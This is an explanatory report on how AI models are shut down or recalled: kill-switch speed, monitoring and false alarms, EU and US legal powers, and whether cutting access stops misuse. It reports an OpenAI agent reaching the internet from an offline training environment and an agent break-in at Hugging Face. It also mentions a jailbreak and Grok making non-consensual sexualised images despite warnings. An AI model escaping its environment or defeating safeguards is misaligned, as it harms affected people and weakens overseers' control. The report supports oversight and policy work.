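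The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's internal research, such as training and evaluation, not to ChatGPT or the public API. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking models offline, but doesn't say how long that takes. The figure also excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act, since OpenAI's *Control Room* says output stops within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene".

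On 20 September 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have had no internet connection. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

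Detection took only about 7% of those 162 minutes. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt that took 35 seconds, the agent would have had access for less than 16 minutes, about 90% less. With Fable 5, the same switch would have reduced the exposure by about 5%. A fast switch helps a company most if it already detects problems quickly and lets the person on duty use the switch.

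### Shortening detection and decision

Most of the delay in the public cases came before the order to shut down, so developers could save the most time through better monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining automatic checks of requests and answers, repeated safety tests of models already in use, reports from users and outside researchers, and news coverage. Repeated tests matter because a model can become more dangerous after release, for instance when people connect it to new tools. News coverage would have been enough to reveal Galactica's errors, but a jailbreak that a criminal keeps secret may appear only in the provider's records.

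A report also has to reach someone who is awake. Anthropic's plan for a team to monitor its jailbreak reports around the clock would help, provided the team can at any hour call in people who can judge a serious report.

A trigger is a condition that the developer sets in advance and that starts a response when someone finds it has been met. Setting it in advance saves the developer from arguing about standards during an emergency. In O'Brien and colleagues' pathogen example, the developer calls an emergency meeting even if someone has only designed a harmless organism using the abilities needed to design a pathogen. This lets the developer respond to a demonstration of those abilities before anyone builds a weapon.

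Anthropic and the government had no agreed trigger in June 2026, and they spent part of the Friday disputing whether Amazon's finding was serious. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that could provide one, but the company promises immediate countermeasures only after it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe. If confirmation took nearly as long as the two weeks that Anthropic and its partners spent on Amazon's report, most of the harm might occur before the countermeasures began. A temporary restriction during testing, such as a stricter filter, would reduce that risk.

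Somebody must also have the authority to act on the trigger. O'Brien and colleagues want a written plan that names who decides what, how a junior analyst's concern reaches senior managers, and who takes over when those managers are unavailable. They leave open how widely a company should share the power to shut a model down, but they describe an example of sharing such power from car manufacturing. Any worker on Toyota's production line could stop it by pulling the Andon cord. Amazon's customer service agents can similarly take a product off sale after complaints about defects.

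An Andon cord for a hosted model would shorten decision time to the few minutes one employee needs to decide. It would also let one mistaken or malicious employee cut off millions of people. A company could limit this risk by letting many employees pause a single feature or job, but only a few senior staff on a rota withdraw a model. Developers also have commercial reasons to hesitate before cutting off many people, so it is useful to settle who holds these powers before an incident.

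Drills show whether the plan works. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that staff train for the most likely and the most damaging events, including a kind of danger nobody has foreseen. Drills should test the automatic systems as well as the staff. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September when it was needed, and a test on a harmless training run might have exposed the fault earlier. For a public model, a provider could rehearse by removing an old version that few customers use, then measuring how long requests keep succeeding in each region, whether batch jobs stop, and how quickly cloud partners respond. Amazon told its customers about the Fable 5 suspension 36 minutes after Anthropic's status notice, and a joint drill might shorten such a delay.

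A single switch may not be enough to shut down a large model. Stan cites a Bloomberg report in which experts point out that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to keep working when one part fails. This design protects customers from outages, but it also means there are more places that a recall could miss.

### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

Automatic cut-offs reduce decision time to almost nothing. Nuclear power stations use them because an operator might react too slowly. If sensors give abnormal readings, the system shuts the reactor down. Automatic cut-offs are difficult to use for AI models because harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

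Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Automatically blocking each flagged request is tolerable, because a customer who loses one answer can rephrase the question. Withdrawing the whole model at each alarm would be unreasonable, because it would cut off every customer, almost always over a false alarm.

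The choice between an automatic cut and a human check depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, h the harm per hour that a genuine problem causes, t the hours that a person needs to check the alarm, and C the cost of cutting access for nothing. If the person always reaches the right answer, an automatic cut is better on average when

p × h × t > (1 − p) × C

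If p is one in a thousand, cutting access before the check is justified only if the harm during the check would be at least 999 times C, the harm from a mistaken cut. This can easily be true for a single blocked request, where C is tiny. It is rarely true for a whole model, unless several independent warnings have pushed p much higher or the possible harm is catastrophic. Keeping trained staff on duty shortens the check time, t, which weakens the case for automation. If the check takes three minutes instead of three hours, the harm risked by waiting falls by a factor of 60.

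Human checkers can also develop what O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue. Someone who has dismissed 999 false alarms may dismiss the thousandth alarm even if it is real. Developers can reduce false alarms by adjusting the monitor after each one and by filtering out harmless causes such as approved security tests. But a higher alarm threshold also makes the monitor miss more real problems, so developers may spend less time checking alarms but take longer to detect a problem.

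The harm from a false alarm also depends on how quickly the service can return. O'Brien and colleagues compare shutdowns with the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which companies paused when a single participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine had caused the illness. An independent board then investigated, and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to resume one of its trials. A provider that suspends its own model on a weak suspicion can restore it the same afternoon if the suspicion proves wrong. Anthropic could not do that with Fable 5 because it needed the government's agreement.

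## Who can order a shutdown, and on what legal ground

A provider can withdraw its own model under its contracts with customers. A government needs a law that covers the model, and the laws available in the European Union and the United States in 2026 work very differently.

### The provider's contracts and promises

A company that runs a model needs nobody's permission to stop running it, but it may owe its customers continued service. Providers therefore reserve the right to suspend service. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms let the company cut off some or all of a customer's service if it reasonably believed that the service was under attack or at risk, the customer had broken certain rules, or the law prohibited providing the service. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give notice and accepted no liability for the customer's losses.

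The suspension of Fable 5 only partly fits these terms. The government had made it unlawful to supply foreign nationals without a licence, but Anthropic also cut off Americans, whom it could still lawfully supply. In a lawsuit against the government, Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

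Suspension clauses work best when the customer is at fault. If the model itself is dangerous and no customer is at fault, a retirement clause may be a better basis for a shutdown. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to shorten its usual notice before retiring a model for safety or compliance reasons.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a released model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for a risky subject. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025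 dealt mainly with the safeguards a model needs before release.

A promise of this kind depends on the company's own judgement of the danger. Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak trivial in June 2026, so it saw no reason to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A government is likely to want a shutdown most when the developer disagrees about the risk.

### Who acts under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides this power between national authorities and the European Commission, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a "hybrid enforcement model". The division depends on what has gone wrong and who built the product:

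| What has to be stopped | Who acts | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system that breaks the rules | Its provider, without waiting for an order | Article 20 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| A risky system that one company built on another's model | Usually a national authority | Article 79 | 2 August 2026 |
| A system built by the developer of the underlying model | Usually the Commission's AI Office | Articles 75 to 75d | 2 August 2026 |
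| A general-purpose model | The Commission | Article 93 | 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a company sells an online tool that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as a high-risk use. Once the company has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act's accuracy requirements, even if it has not yet established this, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the employers who use the tool. If the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, as the European Commission's text of the article sets out.

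Article 20 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk systems. It will now apply to the recruitment tool from 2 December 2027, and to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because providers often update hosted products, many of these products may soon lose the exemption, depending on which updates count as significant.

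Article 79, which the 2026 regulation left unchanged, allows national authorities to act even if the provider is unwilling to. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

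Fifteen working days is about three weeks, longer than the suspension of Fable 5, though an authority can set a much shorter deadline. Until the high-risk rules apply, Article 79 is useful mainly against breaches of rules already in force. One of these rules, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose and systems whose providers have failed to take reasonable precautions against generating such images.

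Many EU member states were slow to prepare for this work. The deadline for notifying the Commission of their single contact points was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The 2026 regulation moved an important group of products from national authorities to the AI Office, which now has exclusive competence over AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. ChatGPT and the Claude app are examples. A recruitment firm that builds on Claude still answers to a national authority. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities keep several sensitive fields, including law enforcement and AI in regulated products.

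The AI Office can order a recall, using the same powers as a national market surveillance authority. Before removing a system from a country's market, it must notify that country's authority. A company that defies an order for corrective action can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the office may take up to four months to say whether it will, which is too slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online.

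### Article 93 and its use so far

Article 93 covers the models themselves, including models that other companies reach only through an API. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. But a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

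The threshold for a recall is vague. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk (roughly, a danger on the scale of the whole EU market), the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article makes a recall easier to justify than safeguards, even though a recall is the harshest measure. A court would probably require stronger evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

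The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. In June 2026, such a dialogue might have ended with Anthropic's promise of a new classifier instead of a shutdown.

EU product law also gives companies a right to be heard, and the AI Act extends this right to providers of general-purpose models. An authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before ordering a measure. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

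By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to remove a model. It had begun with requests for information, and the AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

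Soon afterwards, on 11 September, a journalist asked about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside computer systems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as the first test of the EU's AI rules.

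OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in a test environment. Closing a public API does not stop the developer from running the same model in its own laboratory, so requiring safer testing would have been more useful than a recall. The European Commission also has to learn about a problem before it can respond. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

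### The export-control letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the United States had no law for recalling an AI model, so the government used export controls. Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and lawyers have since examined its legal grounds.

It was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

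Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

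An export rule reached people inside the United States through the following steps:

1. The Commerce Department treated the models as controlled technology.
2. It treated giving someone access to a model over the internet as a "release" of that technology.
3. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
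4. A French engineer using Fable 5 in Boston on a work visa therefore counted as an export to France, for which Anthropic needed a licence.

The rule would not have applied if the engineer had held a green card, which gives permanent residence. Even checking passports would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have needed to know each foreign citizen's immigration status. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the law firm Steptoe points out that they would have had to cover every affected foreign user.

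The order also created work for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for internal tools that might still send requests to either model, including through another supplier. A company that let foreign staff use either model through such a tool might itself be making a deemed export.

### Is using a model an export?

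The government's case is weakest at the second step. A person who uses Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, to treat remote use of cloud software as not being an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not give BIS this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. Legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, but together with the bureau's own opinions it is strong evidence against the government's reading.

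The government could reply that training a second model on Fable 5's answers, known as distillation, would eventually give away the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing Fable 5 to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. It is hard to see why possible distillation should make an ordinary answer a controlled release when possible reconstruction does not make object code one.

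Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. An answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might meet that definition, and the user undoubtedly receives it. But this theory supports a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. Lutnick's letter targeted the two models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

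The military-intelligence ground has a different weakness, which is that it concerns particular countries, while the letter required a licence for foreign persons everywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. Stopping a Canadian accountant from using Fable 5 does little to keep it from Chinese intelligence. The government could argue that spies use foreign accounts, but the same concern would apply to accounts in American names.

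No court has settled these questions. Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government withdrew the controls without conceding that they were unlawful, so it could try the same method again. Courts may often never rule on a short suspension, because it can end before a judge decides.

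### Speed against process

The main argument for the export-control route is speed. If officials believe that foreign attackers can unlock a dangerous ability, waiting for a full hearing could give the attackers weeks to use it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* says that, on this view, the order is a conservative choice because the government stops the export first and settles the technical dispute later. The law firm finds this argument persuasive, as did some Democrats, including Senator Mark Kelly, who agreed with the administration and called the models' potential reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning."

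The argument for shutting down a product over a feared harm is stronger for a hosted model than for most products, because the provider can restore access if the fear proves mistaken. If nobody has to justify the order by a set date, the argument is weaker. Anthropic says it had to infer what it was supposed to repair.

BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that an "is informed" letter did not require the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application gets. He also denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said it followed the government's own assessment of the risk, a task he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

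That assessment is not public. The Financial Times reported that agencies in the same department had approved Fable 5 just before its launch. If that is right, something changed their view within the week, probably Amazon's jailbreak. An independent reviewer could have checked whether the new evidence justified the change.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether rival models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. A good recall law would settle most of these questions before an emergency.

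The reasons eventually given for lifting the order did not establish how strong another developer's safeguards must be. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he found appropriate safeguards in place when he allowed the partial return on 26 June.

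Critics also objected to the choice of law. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. If companies that stay out of the review system risk losing their products overnight, the system is not entirely voluntary.

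R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more broadly that all software has flaws, so a government that can shut down a model whenever somebody reports one has a "kill-switch" over the whole industry. This is a good reason to allow shutdowns only for flaws above a minimum severity. It is a weaker reason to deny the government this power altogether, because some flaws could be catastrophic and a developer may misjudge them.

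Anthropic does not oppose such a power. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a similar position in an essay earlier that month. Rozenshtein quotes him as requiring that a third-party assessment find unacceptable risks and that the law protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic has an obvious interest in a procedure that gives developers more chance to object, but it committed itself to the principle before it received the letter.

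A shutdown order can be both fast and fair if it is temporary. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately on written grounds, require them to give the developer the evidence within a day, and end the suspension after a week unless an independent panel renewed it. Like this design, the EU's rule for urgent cases requires a prompt review after the authority acts, but it sets no expiry date.

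### SB 1047 and the bills before Congress

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to state in advance when it would use this ability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

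The bill's limit to copies "controlled by a developer" matched what is technically possible. The bill also required large computing providers to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. It did not give any official a general power to order a shutdown whenever a model seemed dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

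A successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the shutdown duty. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore penalise a company that promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions and then fails to do so, although a company can reduce this risk by promising less.

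Three proposals before Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what surrounds that power:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model would have no fixed federal standard to rest on.
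- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This could prevent some recalls, but a model that has passed government tests can still cause alarm after its launch, as Fable 5 did.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of a problem in a released model sooner. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

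### One country's order and a worldwide service

A government's authority normally ends at its borders, but a hosted model may have users in most countries. Suppose the Commission requires Calder, the imaginary provider with 2,000 business customers, to withdraw version 3.2 from the EU, where 400 of those customers are based. Calder can comply by blocking access from the EU, and the other 1,600 customers keep the model. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in 2023 in response to an order from the country's data protection authority.

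A regional block protects people only from harm caused by using the model inside the region. If version 3.2 gives dangerous medical advice, most of the Europeans it could hurt are using it in Europe, and the block protects them. If the danger is that criminals use the model to attack hospitals, a criminal in Brazil can still use it against a hospital in Poland. If the criminals are spread across regions in the same proportions as Calder's customers, the block would stop at most a fifth of them, and fewer if some connect through servers abroad. A global cutoff would stop all of them from using version 3.2, but the Commission would be deciding for 1,600 customers outside its jurisdiction.

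The US order of June 2026 also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking access by region could not satisfy it. A government that wants a regional cutoff therefore has to define its order by territory. If it defines the order by nationality and the provider cannot check nationality, the provider has to cut off everyone, including the government's own citizens.

The developer's home government also has more leverage than others. If Calder disliked the Commission's terms, it could leave the European market and keep operating elsewhere. Anthropic could not escape the Commerce Department the same way, because its headquarters and much of its staff are in the United States. A US order can therefore remove its models from every market.

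Other governments had no say in the June decision. The European Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences and warned that the controls should not discriminate against America's partners and allies, according to a Reuters report carried in Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic de a restricţiona accesul la modelele*. The Commission had no power to make Anthropic restore the service in Europe.

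Lutnick's letter of 26 June used a narrower method. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then had to check only whether a request came from an approved organisation, which it could do, and no longer needed to know the user's nationality.

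## Whether cutting access stops the harmful use

Suppose someone still shut out of Mythos 5 after Lutnick's letter of 26 June had been using a stolen account to break into hospital computers. Cutting off access makes the hospitals safer only if that person cannot continue by other means.

### Three conditions and a simple model

Cutting access ends a harmful activity completely if the user cannot regain access, no substitute is good enough, and the user has not already obtained enough to do the harm. Each condition could fail in the case of the fraudulent marketing firm that Calder suspended. The firm could open a new account under another name, or have a rival company's model write its investment offers. It could also send out the 1,170 offers it already had.

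The first two conditions usually hold for some users and fail for others. A simple model combines them:

remaining harm = r + (1 − r) × s × u

Here r is the share of harmful users who regain access, and s is the share of the others who switch to a substitute. The relative usefulness of the substitute, u, is the harm a user does with it divided by the harm the same user would have done with the original model. The result is the remaining harm as a fraction of the harm that would have happened without the cut, so 0 means the cut ended the harm and 1 means it didn't reduce it. The calculation assumes that all users do equal harm and that those who regain access do as much as before.

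The following numbers are invented. They compare a rare capability, finding unknown flaws in hospital software, with a common one, writing scam emails:

| | Rare capability | Common capability |
|---|---|---|
| Share who regain access (r) | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the others who switch (s) | 50% | 90% |
| Relative usefulness of the substitute (u) | 10% | 95% |
| Remaining harm | 24% | 88% |

For the rare capability, the share of harm that remains after the cut is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.24. For the common one, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.88. The cut therefore prevents about three quarters of the harm from the rare capability but only about an eighth from the common one, even though the same share of users gets back in.

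Suppose the provider then introduces strict identity checks that halve the share of users who return. Remaining harm from the rare capability falls from 24% to 14.5%, but harm from the common one falls only from 88% to 87%, because nearly everyone the checks keep out finds another model that is almost as good. Identity checks are therefore most useful when the model can do something other models can't.

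The formula leaves out the third condition. If users have already saved enough material to do a share *a* of the harm, and the cut affects only the rest, the total is *a* + (1 − *a*) × remaining harm. When *a* is 50%, the figure for the rare capability rises from 24% to 62%, and no later improvement in the provider's controls can bring it below 50%.

### How often companies restrict a system after an incident

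Restrictions are a common response to reported AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the responses each article reported. The model found at least one response in 6,902 articles. A formatting fault eliminated nine of these, and the model classified the remaining 6,893 using up to five labels each from a list of 32.

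Two of the labels cover cuts in access. "System and feature restrictions" include disabling a capability and taking a whole model offline, while "usage and access limitations" include halting a service in one country and pausing a product's rollout. At least one of the two appears in 19.5% to 25.2% of the records, depending on the database. The total is between 1,340 and 1,740 records. Legal and regulatory action is more common, at 33.5% to 44.6%.

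These figures are shares of news articles, so an incident that several outlets covered can count several times. Journalists are also more likely to hear of a lawsuit than of a quiet account ban, so the figures may undercount restrictions. On the other hand, the labels include steps that a company announced but may never have taken. Some labels are also wrong about the incident. An article about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer received a restriction label, although the only restriction it reported was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news-summary tool.

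The study does not measure whether any response worked, despite the question in its title. Popchanovska and colleagues say that a reported restriction does not establish that harm fell or that the problem did not return, and they propose that future research link responses to later outcomes. A company that disabled a feature after every scandal would produce the same count whether the abuse stopped or moved elsewhere, so evidence on outcomes has to come from individual cases.

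### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in spring 2023, after a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information. OpenAI disabled the service there and restored it about four weeks later, in late April. ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries, which gave economists a natural experiment.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France through records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' activity after the block with the change in the other two countries over the same days. The difference between these changes is the effect of the block if activity would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

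In the first two business days of the block, the chance that an Italian programmer published a software release fell by about 50%, then returned to normal over the next three business days. Releases are rare, so the absolute drop was small. About 2.4% of the programmers published one on a given day, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. These figures are for users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and users without an affiliation showed no effect.

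Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what they would have been without the block. On this scale, 100 is the highest search interest in the period. The average increase over the week was about 21 points. Use of one part of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by roughly 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then returned to work.

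Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that account of productivity in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block, and their code was accepted more often. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave faulty answers about code, which beginners struggled to spot. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems. The 50% fall is still cited, but it comes from an earlier version that Kreitmeir and Raschky have withdrawn in favour of the larger study.

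A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that the productivity of users in Italy immediately fell by 8.7%. It also found that searches for VPNs rose during the block and returned to their earlier level once it ended. The studies differ on how much work the block disrupted, but they show that interest in getting around it rose quickly.

A small measured effect could mean that many programmers regained access or switched to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, which all remained available. It could also mean that ChatGPT had made little difference to their work. *Beyond Code* points out that users who get around a block make its measured effect smaller. If 20% of users (an invented figure) had done so without losing productivity, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 10.9% among the rest.

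Searches for VPNs do not show how many people succeeded in getting around the block. Someone may search for one, find that it costs money and give up. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid such tools on their devices and networks.

### From programmers to criminals

The Italian evidence mainly helps estimate r, the share of users who regain access, and only for regional blocks. If ordinary programmers looked for a way around the block within days just to save effort at work, a criminal with more at stake and no employer's policy to follow could probably get around it too.

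Returning after a suspension for misuse should be harder than getting around the regional block was in Italy, although the Italian data don't measure how much harder. A provider that has banned someone for fraud can look for signs of the same person in new accounts, and that person risks prosecution if the provider finds them. OpenAI had no complaint against individual Italian users and little reason to look for them.

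The data are also weak evidence of whether criminals would switch to another model. A programmer who lost access to ChatGPT could ask Bard the same question. A scammer who wants a polite email in good English has just as many substitutes as the programmer, but someone who wants help with a weapon may have fewer, because the other hosted models may refuse.

The studies also did not measure harm. The authority had acted to protect Italians' personal data, so the people who got around the block were the ones it was meant to protect. A study of malicious use would have to count something like successful frauds or attacks before and after access was cut, and compare the change with that in a group the cut did not affect.

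### The limits on Grok's image tools

The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 provide more direct evidence, because the use that prompted them was abusive. People were asking xAI's chatbot to undress women in photographs, and some of the images showed children. At the peak early that month, Grok did this thousands of times an hour in its public replies on X, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

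By 9 January, xAI had limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription. Anyone blocked on X could therefore switch to the app.

On 14 January, X announced stronger measures, blocking Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and adding further restrictions in places where such content is illegal, without naming them. A week later, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of a mid-January sample of Grok users' content showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weak evidence that the new measures had failed, because the content may date from before or just after the announcement, and a nude image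 does not necessarily show a real person who objected to it.

Nine reporters then tested the restrictions by giving Grok a series of prompts. It continued to produce sexualised images of people even after the reporters warned it that the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026). The fuller text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that some of the warnings described the subjects as vulnerable or said that the pictures would humiliate them. xAI did not answer detailed questions and repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

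The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the images in such large numbers, so the restriction had an effect where xAI applied it. The chatbot remained open, though xAI could have closed that route too. Grok's case is therefore mainly evidence about incomplete cuts, and shows less about what happens when a company closes every route and users try to regain access.

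The private images can also do serious harm, since whoever makes one can post it anywhere. But a public reply on X shows the image to an audience immediately, often in the conversation where the victim posted the original photograph. Stopping those replies removed the harm from that immediate exposure. It is unclear how much abuse remained, because nine reporters can show that Grok still makes such images but not how many people were asking for them.

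### Banned accounts and unofficial resellers

In February 2026, Anthropic described a much more determined effort to keep using a model. The company does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Even so, three Chinese AI developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They wanted Claude's answers as training material for their own models:

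| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
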